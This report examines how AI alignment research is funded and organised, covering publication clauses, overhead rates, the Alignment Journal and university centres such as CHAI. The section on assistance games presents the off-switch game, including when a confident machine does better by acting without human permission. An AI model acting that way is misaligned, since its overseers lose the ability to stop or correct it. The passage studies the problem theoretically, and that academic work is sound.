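Suppose a Stanford doctoral student, their supervisor and two engineers at a nonprofit finish a draft on March 1. The student has proved a theorem that predicts when a network will acquire a new skill during training, and the engineers have tested it on medium-sized models. The student plans to submit a thesis in June. The nonprofit's reviewers worry that companies could use the theorem to train stronger models more cheaply, so they ask for a delay until September 1.

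If the nonprofit paid for the work at Stanford through a sponsored grant, it could have up to 90 days, until May 30, to comment on the draft, but it could not insist on changes. A delay until September would need the Dean's approval, and the supervisor should not have put a student on a project whose terms could delay the thesis. At UC, the outcome would depend on whether six months was "unreasonably long", but a clause giving the nonprofit the final decision would normally be unacceptable.

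If the authors are working together without a grant or contract between their institutions, the publication rules do not stop them from agreeing to delay publication. But the student might find it difficult to refuse if the supervisor has already agreed. The nonprofit can tell its own engineers not to publish and can keep their code private, but it has little power to keep the theorem out of the thesis unless the student has signed a confidentiality agreement. The joint paper would probably stall, since co-authors normally all approve a paper before submitting it, and the student would publish the theory without the experiments.

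Four contract clauses, agreed before the work starts, would settle most of this.

- *Review window.* The nonprofit gets a fixed time to comment on each draft, perhaps 30 days, and the authors may submit the paper if they hear nothing. The clause should not give the nonprofit a right of approval, which Brown forbids and which could end the export exclusion.
- *Thesis carve-out.* No delay applies to the thesis, its defense or anything else the student needs in order to graduate. If either side already suspects that a topic is dangerous, a staff researcher should take it instead.
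- *Confidential information.* The nonprofit may ask the authors to remove secrets that it supplied, such as details of an AI company's unreleased model. Stanford allows this if the nonprofit identifies the exact sentences and does not try to block the paper for any other reason.
- *Ownership and license.* Each institution owns what its own people create, and both release the code under an open license when the paper appears. The contract should also override any visitor's form that contains the words "hereby assign".

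An open license makes ownership much less important, because anyone can use the code. It also makes the release irreversible, so the hazard review has to happen beforehand.

These clauses do not help much with a result that would remain dangerous for ten years. The authors could choose to leave out the most useful experimental details, or the university could approve an exceptional delay with an end date. But a nonprofit that wants a permanent veto would need to do that research with its own employees.

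### Preprints, forum posts and the Alignment Journal

The student's career depends on where the paper appears as well as when. Researchers can post a preprint (a public draft that no journal has refereed) or an article on the online Alignment Forum almost as soon as they finish it. Popular posts can receive close scrutiny, but others may receive none, and academic institutions usually treat the comments as informal. A traditional journal offers more recognition, but its referees may be slow and may not know the alignment literature. The large machine learning conferences are faster, though their referees are often rushed.

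These criticisms come from the Alignment Journal, whose founders want to combine the forums' speed with a journal's standing. In 2026 its editors began inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. The journal is itself a hybrid in a loose sense. Its eight-member senior editorial board includes Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Andrew Saxe of University College London, Daniel Murfet of Timaeus and Vanessa Kosoy, who directs AI research at the nonprofit ALTER. The board makes the scholarly decisions, while two managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, run operations and strategy. The nonprofit Principles of Intelligence hosts the journal legally and financially until it can become independent, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year.

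A senior editor usually recruits an action editor to lead a paper's review. Authors can suggest referees, and researchers can nominate themselves. The founders planned to keep referees anonymous during the review and to publish their names by default if the paper is accepted. One referee writes a "reviewer abstract", a public summary that includes the paper's weaknesses. Authors who cannot accept its wording can withdraw the paper.

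The Alignment Journal also pays its referees, which most journals do not. One proposed scheme would pay $100 plus $20 a page, and double that sum for an excellent review. It would add $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline and $300 for the reviewer abstract. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, finished two weeks early and with the abstract, would earn $1,500. The organizers tried a simpler scheme at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, at a cost of about $850 per paper. First reports arrived promptly, but later replies were slower. There was little conflict over the abstracts. The trial had no unpaid group for comparison, and conference deadlines may explain the promptness.

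The Alignment Journal's scope suits theorists because its editors want impossibility theorems and other negative results, and a paper's main claim must remain significant even without the particular model or dataset studied. With rare exceptions, the journal accepts only papers that are already public as preprints under the authors' names. Its referees therefore cannot confidentially check papers for dangerous results, and a nonprofit has to finish its dual-use review before submission.

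It is too early to know how much the journal will help junior authors. Mathematics departments are used to judging journal papers, but a new journal has no reputation yet. In machine learning, where conferences matter more, authors may have to choose between a conference and the journal because they cannot publish the same paper in both. They can submit a substantial expansion of a conference paper to the journal, but adding omitted proofs is not enough.

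### How often clashes have occurred

In 1970, the US Department of the Interior refused to let the University of California (UC) release the results of a study, relying on a clause that a campus had accepted. UC administrators were then told to reject similar clauses unless the university accepted that there was a strong overriding reason for them. At least one Stanford professor has turned down outside opportunities more than once because their publication restrictions conflicted with the university's policy. The ownership dispute in Stanford v. Roche lasted for years, but it involved a company and a valuable medical test.

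No dispute between a university and an alignment nonprofit over a delayed paper or an invention appears to be on the public record. This is only weak evidence that the two sides' rules are compatible. University contract offices can reject a clause before anyone signs it, and co-authors who disagree about a hazard have little reason to make the disagreement public. Resolution's review is also too new to have produced much of a record. MIRI expected its policy to make collaboration harder but did not publish a count of the projects it lost. Such losses may be more common than open disputes, since a professor who dislikes a nonprofit's terms can work with someone else.

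## What money records show about overhead, gifts and grants

A university and a nonprofit that work together have to settle who pays for overhead, such as buildings and accountants. A $1 million award can leave between about $590,000 and $910,000 for alignment research, depending on the university, the funder and whether the money is a gift or a grant. Published rates are good evidence of what funders offer and universities ask for, but they don't show the exceptions that deans approve privately.

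### How US universities get their overhead rates

Each American university negotiates its overhead rate with one of two federal offices, according to *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Indirect Costs* by Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. The Department of Health and Human Services usually renegotiates every four years, and the Office of Naval Research usually does so every year. The rate then applies to grants from all federal agencies.

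The university starts with its audited accounts. It sorts shared costs, such as building maintenance and administration, into pools and works out how much of each pool supports research. The rate is research's share of these costs divided by the direct costs of research. Federal officials may spend months checking the figures and may visit the campus to see how it uses its space, according to Attain Partners' *Indirect Cost Rates and Recovery* (2026), a consultants' report for two university associations. Universities cannot include the costs of fundraising, athletics or classroom buildings. Administrative costs have been capped at 26 percentage points of a university's rate since 1991, after Congress investigated claims that universities had overcharged. Independent research institutes have no such cap. Berg found that, among the 100 institutions with the most NIH funding in 2024, the ten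 with the highest rates were all independent research institutes or freestanding hospitals.

The overhead rate applies only to part of a grant, called modified total direct costs. These include salaries, benefits, supplies, services, travel and the first $50,000 of each subaward, money the university passes to another organization for part of the project. They exclude equipment and buildings. Under Harvard University's *Policy for the Application of Indirect Costs to Sponsored Awards* (2013), they also exclude students' tuition and stipends.

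Berg gives the example of a project with $300,000 in direct costs, including $90,000 of equipment exempt from overhead, at a university with a 55 percent rate. The overhead is 0.55 × $210,000 = $115,500, or 27.8 percent of the total grant of $415,500. The difference between the negotiated rate and overhead's share of the grant causes a lot of confusion. The 100 institutions Berg covers had negotiated rates of 43 to 96.9 percent, but overhead made up only 21.8 to 37 percent of the money they received. A theory group buys little equipment, so nearly its whole budget, apart from student support, would be charged overhead at the full rate.

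### Coefficient Giving's 10 percent rule

Most alignment philanthropy pays overhead at far less than the federal rate. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities' overhead to 10 percent of total direct costs. At that limit, a $1.1 million grant pays for $1 million of research and $100,000 of overhead. The policy sets no rate for nonprofits.

Under a second clause, which matters more to hybrid arrangements, the university that receives the grant may not charge overhead on money it transfers to subgrantees or subcontractors. If $400,000 of the $1 million goes to a nonprofit, the university can charge 10 percent only on the remaining $600,000, so its overhead falls from $100,000 to $60,000. If the funder still awards $1.1 million, most of the $40,000 difference can go to research.

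Coefficient Giving added this clause sometime between April 2024 and July 2026. The earlier version of the policy, Open Philanthropy's *Policy on Indirect Costs*, did not include it. The charity evaluator GiveWell made a similar change. Its *Policy on Indirect Costs* (2023) let universities charge 10 percent of all direct costs for overhead, but by July 2025 they could count only the first $25,000 of each subgrant. The Gates Foundation's *Historical Indirect Cost Policy* gives the reason for such limits, which is that a grantee that passes money to a third party generally has few indirect costs of its own. The foundation still paid overhead on the first $100,000 of each subgrant.

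For a $400,000 subgrant, a university with a 55 percent federal rate could charge a federal agency $27,500 in overhead. It could charge Gates $10,000 a year under the older policy, GiveWell $2,500 and Coefficient Giving nothing. But the university's contracts office still has to write the agreement, check the nonprofit's invoices and answer for any misspent money. A professor and a nonprofit planning a joint project may therefore do better to ask for two separate grants. The funder then has two grantees to supervise, but the university no longer has to manage the nonprofit's share for free.

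### Who pays the difference

Universities can ask for much more overhead than funders pay. Under Harvard's *FAS and SEAS Policy on Assessments and Indirect Costs*, which covers its arts and sciences faculty and its engineering school, companies are expected to pay at least 68.5 percent in overhead for research on campus. If that rate applies to all of a project's $1 million in direct costs, the overhead is at least $685,000, compared with $100,000 from Coefficient Giving.

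Harvard FAS asks foundations for only 15 percent in overhead, but a Coefficient Giving grant pays less than that. On a grant with $1 million in direct costs, the shortfall is $50,000, and the professor has to find that money before Harvard will accept the grant. The professor can use unrestricted research money or charge the grant for things the university normally pays for, such as rent, administrative staff or part of the professor's own salary. A professor who can do neither may ask for a waiver, but Harvard FAS expects waivers to be rare, and the dean's office has to authorize any above $50,000.

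Harvard FAS has exemptions that could help junior theorists. It accepts the funder's own overhead rate for student fellowships, postdoctoral fellowships and early-career awards. An early-career award qualifies only if the funder reserved it for early-career researchers and the professor is untenured and within ten years of the PhD. Harvard FAS also lowers its rate for companies to 26 percent when at least half of the Harvard team's work is done off campus. A company sponsoring a joint project could therefore save a lot if the Harvard researchers worked mainly in the nonprofit's office.

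A funder can make these negotiations easier by publishing its overhead rate. Harvard University tells its staff to look up a foundation's public policy when they prepare a budget, and it accepts published rates below its own, subject to each school's minimum. Coefficient Giving's 10 percent rate is not unusual. Carnegie Mellon University's *Foundation Indirect Cost Policies* (2023), a list compiled for its staff, includes many foundations that pay no overhead. The Simons Foundation pays up to 20 percent, and the MacArthur Foundation pays 29 percent.

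Small differences in wording also change how much overhead a university can charge. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026), a call for AI safety proposals, limits overhead to 10 percent of the whole award. On a $1 million grant, that is $100,000, or about 11 percent of direct costs. Coefficient Giving would allow about $91,000. Astera Institute's *Our Indirect Costs Policy* bars overhead unless Astera agrees to it in writing, and then caps it at 10 percent of the award.

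### When a gift leaves less than a grant

Whether money counts as a gift depends on its terms, whatever the donor calls it. A donor can usually restrict a gift to a purpose, such as alignment theory, and still ask for a general report on how the university spent it. But if the donor wants particular results, a detailed budget, rights in the research or the return of unspent money, the university will normally treat the money as a sponsored grant. A donor who makes a gift gives up most of the power to intervene in how it is used within the stated purpose. The gift usually belongs to the university, so it may stay there if the professor it funds leaves.

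Gifts are often cheaper than grants because the negotiated overhead rate doesn't apply to them, but many universities take a percentage of gifts too. Under the University of Pennsylvania's *Indirect Cost Recovery* (2015), a school or center keeps 20 percent of a restricted program gift unless its dean or director decides otherwise. At that rate, a $1 million gift leaves $800,000 for the research, while a $1 million grant with 10 percent overhead leaves about $909,000. The levy helps pay for heating, computing support and human resources, and also for fundraising, which universities cannot include in their federal rates.

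At Harvard FAS, a gift and a Coefficient Giving grant of the same size can leave almost the same amount for research. Harvard charges 15 percent on gift spending, so a $1 million gift pays for about $870,000 of research. A $1 million Coefficient Giving grant has about $909,000 in direct costs, but about $864,000 remains if the professor covers the overhead shortfall by charging $45,000 of Harvard's usual expenses to the grant.

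The table compares what is left of $1 million if all the direct spending carries overhead.

| Award | Charge | Left for research |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving grant | 10% of direct costs | $909,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences grant | 10% of the whole award | $900,000 |
| Gift to Harvard FAS | 15% of spending | $870,000 |
| Coefficient Giving grant to Harvard FAS, with the shortfall charged to the grant | 15% of direct costs in total | $864,000 |
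| Program gift to Penn | 20% of the gift | $800,000 |
| Company grant to Harvard FAS | 68.5% of direct costs | $593,000 |

How a professor spends the money can change how gifts and grants compare. Harvard FAS does not apply its gift charge to direct student support, so a professor who spent $300,000 of the gift on doctoral stipends would have about $909,000 in total for research, the same as from a grant with 10 percent overhead and no shortfall to cover.

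A gift may still be worth the extra cost ($109,000 at Penn) if the professor is likely to change the research question. The extra cost is harder to justify for a team running a fixed set of experiments.

The MacArthur Foundation applies its standard overhead rate to a university research project but not to flexible support for a separately managed center within a university, according to its *Indirect Cost Policy FAQs*. A hosted center may therefore have to negotiate its overhead separately, even with a funder that has a published rate.

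### Sending money through an outside charity

A donor can avoid university overhead on some expenses by giving to a support nonprofit, such as BERI, instead. The nonprofit has its own costs and may charge a fee. If it keeps a fraction f of the donation, 1 − f remains for research. A university grant with an overhead rate of r on all direct costs leaves 1/(1 + r). The outside charity is therefore cheaper when

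f < r/(1 + r).

A donation leaves more for research than a grant with Coefficient Giving's 10 percent overhead rate only if the charity keeps less than 9.1 percent of the donation. If the grant instead paid the 68.5 percent rate that Harvard FAS asks of companies, the charity could keep up to 40.7 percent and still leave more for research.

If a charity keeps 8 percent of a $1 million donation and spends the rest itself on engineers and computing for a research group, the group gets $920,000 of help, slightly more than from a direct grant at 10 percent overhead. But if the charity passes the $920,000 to the university as a grant with 10 percent overhead, only about $836,000 is left, because both organizations have taken a share. Donors who give through an intermediary can face both charges. Giving What We Can's *Policy on indirect costs* limits universities to 10 percent when the charity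 passes donations to a particular project, but both organizations can still take a share.

An outside charity also cannot easily take over every expense from the university. It can pay an engineer or a cloud computing bill, but a professor's salary and doctoral students' stipends usually go through the university's payroll. If the charity's engineer works in a campus office, the university still pays for the office, so part of the saving is a cost the donor has moved to the university.

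### The federal dispute over a 15 percent cap

On February 7, 2025, NIH (2025) announced that it would pay no more than 15 percent for overhead. The Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Defense announced similar caps. The NIH notice used private philanthropy as evidence, since many foundations paid no overhead, the Gates Foundation paid universities at most 10 percent, and universities "readily accept" their grants. A university that took a low-overhead grant for alignment research therefore unintentionally helped the government argue that the university could manage on less.

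Berg objects that foundation grants are too small to support this comparison. In Berg's example, a university receives $170 million a year from federal agencies, including $47.6 million for overhead. Foundations give it another $10 million for direct costs, plus 15 percent for overhead. If the university turned down the foundation grants, it would lose $10 million for research and $1.5 million for overhead. Cutting its federal overhead rate to 15 percent would cost it between $29 million and $35 million a year, depending on which direct costs the rate applied to. So universities can afford to accept low rates from foundations partly because foundations supply a small share of their money, and they couldn't necessarily accept the same rates from every funder.

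Universities and their associations sued, and the courts blocked the caps. Congress then added language to several 2026 spending laws to preserve negotiated rates (Zhang, 2026, *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs*). The main proposed replacement for the system, the 2025 Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) model, would have universities justify indirect costs for each grant instead of applying one rate across the institution. A theory group might benefit because it would no longer help pay for laboratories it doesn't use. However, researchers might have to do more of the accounting, and it is unclear whether total overhead would rise or fall. The White House's Office of Management and Budget has warned that the model could increase payments to large organizations without simplifying the system.

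In May 2026 OMB proposed a broader rule on federal grants. It would leave negotiated overhead rates in place but have agencies prefer institutions with lower rates when applications were otherwise equal. It would also stop grants from covering some expenses, including most publication fees. Three university associations, COGR, AAU and APLU (2026), warned that the proposal would reduce what universities recover even without a cap.

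OMB has not yet finalized the rule. Congress delayed it until mid-December 2026, according to *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026), and a legal challenge is likely. NSF proposed its own version but dropped it in November, according to *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026). The protections for negotiated rates are also unsettled for 2027. Congress is still negotiating that year's spending bills, and temporary funding runs out on December 11, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (Stand Up for Science Foundation).

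There is little evidence that the dispute has made universities less willing to accept low-overhead grants. Harvard FAS began its current policy in November 2025, nine months after the NIH notice, but the policy's threshold is older than the dispute because Harvard already had a budget template for awards below 15 percent in the 2019 fiscal year. Berg reports that a few institutions refuse foundation grants that pay much less than their negotiated rates, but does not name them or say that the number has grown.

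The dispute could make universities less willing to accept low overhead rates, because those that expect to lose federal overhead have less money to subsidize other grants. It could also make them more willing, because those that have lost federal research grants may welcome any replacement. Alignment groups are also unusual in getting much of their money from a few large funders. If a university wanted to attract Coefficient Giving's planned spending, turning down the funder's 10 percent overhead rate would be expensive.

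### The Alignment Project

The UK AISI's Alignment Project funds universities and nonprofits under the same rules. It started in July 2025 with £15 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the total at more than £27 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. With about 60 projects in the first round, the average award is roughly £450,000.

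Researchers at universities, start-ups and nonprofits worldwide could apply to the Alignment Project, as could independent teams. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), independent researchers would usually be paired with an organization that would manage the grant. The main applicant had to have an employment contract with the host organization, so most doctoral students could take part in a project but not lead it.

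The Alignment Project pays all eligible costs, including overhead. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* lets applicants claim no overhead, claim 20 percent of labor costs without further documents, or submit their own calculation for UK AISI to review. The 20 percent option is generous to theorists, whose main expense is salaries. A project that spends £400,000 on salaries and £50,000 on travel and equipment could claim £80,000, or almost 18 percent of its direct costs. Under Coefficient Giving's rule, a university could charge £45,000, or 10 percent. The two rules would give the same amount if salaries made up half of the direct costs.

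On a joint project, only the host organization can claim overhead. If a university hosts the project and pays a nonprofit's engineers, the nonprofit cannot claim its rent and accountants as overhead. Coefficient Giving's rule instead stops the university from charging overhead on the nonprofit's share, but doesn't limit what the nonprofit charges. A team applying to both funders might therefore want a different lead organization for each.

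The Alignment Project's payment terms favor organizations with savings. UK AISI usually pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones. In exceptional cases, it makes one payment in advance. A university can cover a few months of salaries, but a new nonprofit may not be able to. The grant is also less flexible than a gift. The funding agreement is generally not negotiable, and it ends if the lead researcher moves to another university. A professor who resigned mid-project to join a nonprofit would probably have to apply again.

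The Alignment Project took more than five months to go from its first application deadline, September 10, 2025, to publishing its list of recipients on February 20, 2026. UK AISI had planned to announce decisions in November. Resolution's much larger grant took six weeks, though Coefficient Giving was considering only one organization. The Alignment Project's grants are also usually limited to two years, which suits doctoral students poorly. The money can support students while they work on a project, but UK AISI did not intend it to cover a full four-year PhD.

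Future funding is uncertain. In February, UK AISI said that applications for a second round would open in the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, although UK AISI expected to offer other academic grants. A university that hired a postdoc based on the February announcement would have risked its own money.

### The case for and against low caps

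A low cap on indirect costs lets funders buy much more research with the same money. The NIH also objected in its notice that indirect costs are hard for funders to oversee, because by definition nobody can easily assign them to one project. Coefficient Giving has not published detailed reasons for its cap, but both arguments would apply to it.

Universities reply that the costs remain when a funder refuses to pay them. Harvard FAS says it has to divert money from other priorities to make up the difference. Attain Partners reports that American universities failed to recover $6.8 billion of indirect costs in 2023, not counting administrative costs above the 26 percent cap. Universities reported that figure themselves, and their associations paid for the study, but when a foundation pays less than its share of heating and accounting, the university does have to cover the rest from other income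 or spend less.

The disagreement depends partly on whether a funder should pay the average cost of research or only the extra cost of its own project. A university's overhead rate is an average that covers chemistry laboratories and animal facilities as well as mathematicians' offices. Another grant to a professor who already has an office may add little cost beyond some accounting, which 10 percent could well cover, but a hosted center with 30 staff needs floor space, hiring support and lawyers to review its contracts. Low caps are therefore easier to justify for small theory grants than for large centers, although Coefficient Giving's published rule applies the same rate to both.

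Some funders avoid fixed rates. Under the Hewlett Foundation's *Indirect Cost Policy* (2019), applicants budget for their actual indirect costs, and the foundation gives general operating support when it can. An alignment funder could keep its cap and still cover more of these costs by paying for a center's rent and a grants administrator as direct costs. Harvard University tells its staff to budget this way wherever possible when a foundation's rate is low. The funder would get less research for its money than the 10 percent rate suggests, but the university would have less reason to refuse the center.

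## Alignment centers inside universities

A professor who directs a center on campus avoids most of the rules on outside work, because the center's research is part of the university job. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley has worked this way for ten years. It has trained many alignment researchers and published at leading AI conferences, but it has had few engineers, one main donor and one director. It is unclear who has paid for most of its work since the five-year term of its largest grant ended in early 2026.

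### CHAI's grants

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has led CHAI since it opened in August 2016, when CHAI published *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Open Philanthropy had several reasons for its launch grant besides establishing the subject within machine learning. Its staff had found that philanthropists who built new fields often funded academic centers. The staff knew of no other mainstream academic as senior as Russell who was as focused on the risks of advanced AI. Russell did not plan to announce a center without substantial new funding, and the staff knew of no other donor likely to provide it soon.

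Open Philanthropy published no explicit reservations, perhaps partly because UC Berkeley staff reviewed its grant page in advance. But its forecast was cautious, giving a 50 percent chance that, two years later, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisers.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy added a small grant for research by doctoral students and postdocs. It made the renewal grant in January 2021 to support more research and student training, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money.

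| Grant | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2016, five years | $5,555,550 | $1,111,110 |
| Supplement, 2019, two years | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Renewal, 2021, five years | $11,955,246 | $2,391,049 |

Russell estimated in 2016 that CHAI could eventually spend about $7 million a year, so even the renewal covered only about a third of that. Open Philanthropy changed the amount of the renewal in April 2024. The three grants now total $17.7 million. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* put the total at just over $17.1 million in June 2022, so the change probably added $500,000 to $600,000.

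CHAI was still active after the five-year renewal ended. Its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) announced a four-day meeting in June 2026, with about 250 people invited. Russell was still its director, according to *Stuart Russell*, a profile by the conference organizer DLD that includes a video from 2026. But the latest annual report listed on CHAI's website covers the period up to May 2023, and it is unclear whether CHAI has a new grant or is spending what remained of the renewal.

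Open Philanthropy was still supporting people around CHAI in 2025. In February of that year it gave $775,000 to a laboratory led by Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's founding professors, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*. Open Philanthropy also pays for CHAI's interns through the support nonprofit BERI. That grant was originally $500,000 over two years, and a May 2025 update raised it to $1,050,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*. Neither grant pays for CHAI's own postdocs or its director's research.

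### Who works at CHAI and who decides what they study

In April 2022 CHAI had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated professors, about 30 doctoral students and postdocs, and five staff, according to *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022). Over the following year it added three postdocs, four affiliated professors and two doctoral students, while four students finished their doctorates. Its size in 2026 is less certain.

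CHAI's professors hold posts in ordinary university departments. The founding group included two computer scientists at Cornell and two at the University of Michigan, who kept their jobs. The psychologist Tom Griffiths stayed on CHAI's faculty list after moving from Berkeley to Princeton. This arrangement is much simpler than a joint appointment, but it gives CHAI little claim on these professors' time.

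Doctoral students apply to Berkeley's regular graduate programs, and CHAI does not review or comment on their applications, according to CHAI's *Work With Us*. Although the center can attract students to alignment, it therefore cannot admit a promising mathematician whom a department has rejected.

CHAI has not published a breakdown of how its students are paid. Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and at least one student won a fellowship from the Hertz Foundation, which supports doctoral students in science. Dividing the renewal's $2.4 million a year among the roughly 35 students, postdocs and staff CHAI had in 2022 gives about $68,000 each. That amount would have had to cover pay, tuition, benefits, travel and overhead, so other grants, fellowships or teaching jobs probably covered some of the cost.

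CHAI's postdocs, whom it calls research fellows, get two years of funding, which CHAI can extend to three. Their pay follows Berkeley's salary scales, so CHAI is still bound by the university's pay limits despite its philanthropic funding. BERI, rather than the university, employs Russell's executive assistant, who works at CHAI.

CHAI did not have a large permanent engineering team, though a theorist there could get some help with experiments. CHAI's *Our People* lists two research engineers from 2018 to 2021. One left for Google, and the other began a master's degree in Zurich. A third, who had built software at Dropbox, joined a project on recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media.

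Russell sets CHAI's general direction, which is to develop AI systems that are provably beneficial to people, but individual researchers choose much of their own work. CHAI promises its fellows "considerable freedom" and doesn't require previous experience in AI safety. The ten researchers CHAI introduced to prospective interns worked on subjects as different as probabilistic inference, human-AI cooperation and biased medical data. This freedom suits theorists, but CHAI cannot easily put 30 people on one problem as a result.

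### Assistance games

Designers usually give an AI system a fixed objective, and a capable system will pursue it even if they left out something important. CHAI's main line of theory addresses this weakness with assistance games, in which the machine tries to achieve what a human wants without knowing exactly what that is.

Formally, the human and the machine are two players who receive the same payoff,

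R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and the machine's actions, and θ stands for the human's preferences. The human knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it observes the human's behavior. Since both players benefit when the machine learns θ, the human has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to ask.

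Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a Berkeley doctoral student, and his supervisors used a simpler model, the off-switch game, to study when a machine would let a human turn it off. Suppose the machine has a plan whose value to the human, U, is uncertain. Carrying out the plan is worth E[U], the average of its possible values. Switching itself off is worth 0. The machine can also propose the plan and wait. A human who knows U will allow the plan only if U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], and

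E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The machine therefore never does worse by waiting. For example, if the plan has a 70 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 30 percent chance of being worth −10, acting at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average. Waiting is worth 7, because the human blocks the plan whenever it is harmful.

This result depends on the human's judgment. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 7(1 − e) − 3e = 7 − 10e. Once the error rate exceeds 30 percent, the machine does better by acting without permission. A machine that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting, even if the human never makes mistakes. So as a machine learns more about human preferences, its reason to defer weakens. This is dangerous only if the machine is confident and wrong about those preferences.

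CHAI researchers went on to study machines that obey only some orders and humans who are unsure of their own preferences. They also extended the economist John Harsanyi's theorem on combining many people's preferences to cases where those people hold different beliefs. In 2022 Russell described work on turning assistance games into a practical framework as still in its first phase, with only early experiments on real people.

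The university contributed students who were already enrolled. Hadfield-Menell started his doctorate in 2013 and turned toward AI safety at Berkeley. Rohin Shah began his doctorate working on program synthesis, the automatic writing of software, and joined CHAI in his fourth year. A nonprofit would have had to persuade them to leave their degrees or wait for them to finish.

Neighboring departments also helped. Early solutions assumed that the human was perfectly rational and could coordinate with the machine in advance. Jaime Fernández Fisac and other students worked with Griffiths, the psychologist, and Dragan, a roboticist, on a more realistic model, in which the human deliberately teaches and the machine interprets the human's actions as teaching. Their results suggested that this model produced more competent robot collaborators. In 2020 Russell and professors of economics and philosophy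 taught a graduate course on making decisions for many people.

The original theory came from Berkeley's existing laboratories rather than from CHAI. Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Dragan and Pieter Abbeel published the first paper on these games in June 2016, two months before CHAI opened. The first version of the off-switch paper followed in November, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, too soon for the grant to have made much difference. CHAI could at most have helped more people extend the theory.

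### Papers, doctorates and careers

CHAI researchers published 54 papers in the 18 months to December 2021, and its student researchers published 32 in the year to April 2023, according to *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (Russell, 2023). These totals do not show whether output rose or fell, because the second covers only students. The publication lists are also a poor measure of how much alignment theory CHAI produced, because they include work by affiliated professors at other universities, a paper on diagnosing hepatitis B and a widely used test of language models' general knowledge.

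Most of these papers went to selective mainstream conferences. Russell chose this strategy so that the work would reach beyond a small, closed AI safety community, and he believes it helped make the subject respectable. The strategy more clearly helps junior authors, because papers at these conferences count when they apply for academic jobs.

The 2022 report lists six students as finishing doctorates, but one of them, Karthika Mohan, had actually completed a postdoc. The next report lists four doctorates, bringing the total for the two periods to nine. CHAI's website lists later jobs for 15 former doctoral students.

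| Employer | Former doctoral students |
|---|---|
| Companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | 7 |
| AI safety nonprofits | 5 |
| Universities, as professors | 3 |

Several of the students who went to companies stayed in the field. Shah joined a safety team at DeepMind, and Sam Toyer joined one at OpenAI. The students who went to nonprofits include the founder of FAR.AI. Two of the 15 may not have finished their doctorates when CHAI last updated their entries, and some of the job listings are out of date.

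All three professors in the table started their doctorates in 2012 or 2013, before CHAI existed, so it did not recruit them to Berkeley. But the list omits Andrea Bajcsy, who finished at CHAI in the year to May 2023 and became a professor at Carnegie Mellon. Two postdocs, Mohan and Erdem Bıyık, also became professors, so CHAI evidently did not prevent young researchers from getting academic jobs.

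CHAI's effect on its students' prospects is harder to determine. Berkeley would attract excellent computer science students even without an alignment center, and some of CHAI's students would have worked on safety anyway. It would be useful to compare them with students who entered the Berkeley AI Research Lab in the same years but did not join CHAI, but the center's annual reports do not include this comparison.

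The annual workshops are better evidence that CHAI helped people learn about the subject, which was one of Open Philanthropy's original aims. More than 150 people attended online in 2021 and more than 200 in person in 2023. Somebody else might have organized a similar meeting without CHAI, but Russell's reputation and the Berkeley name probably made it easier to attract mainstream academics.

### Centers at Carnegie Mellon and Binghamton

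Carnegie Mellon University has a center for conceptual research on AI safety. According to CoRe Safe AI's *Conceptual Research on Safe AI*, the center's researchers want to identify safety problems that current systems do not show but future ones may. They use results from today's models but do not limit themselves to those models. Coefficient Giving funds at least part of the work.

The university already had a theory group in a related area, the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. Its director, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, studies how game theory applies to advanced AI agents. He, Russell and other CHAI researchers wrote a 2022 paper on teamwork. It is unclear from the new center's public description whether the center extends the lab, will replace it or works beside it. If the two share professors and students, counting them as separate organizations would exaggerate the field's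 growth.

The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research opened in November 2026, with its headquarters at Binghamton University. It will independently test the most advanced AI models and plans to recruit researchers in the mathematical foundations of AI, formal verification (proving that a system meets its specification) and alignment. More than 80 scientists will take part while remaining at their home institutions, according to the local news report *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026).

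Donors led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton alumnus and co-founder of Bloomberg, committed $30 million to the center. The State University of New York (SUNY) is investing an initial $25 million, and the state is adding operating and capital support. The center's researchers will use Empire AI, a $500 million public-private computing program. That could give professors much more computing than CHAI's intern grant does, although they will share it with other scientists across the state.

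The Binghamton center does not depend on a founding professor, but its two directors, Greg Morrisett and Jeannette Wing, are interim and already have senior administrative jobs at Cornell Tech and Columbia. State support also makes the center vulnerable to budget cuts and changes of government. Its work with the state's AI oversight office may lead it to favor tests that regulators need now over theory that takes years.

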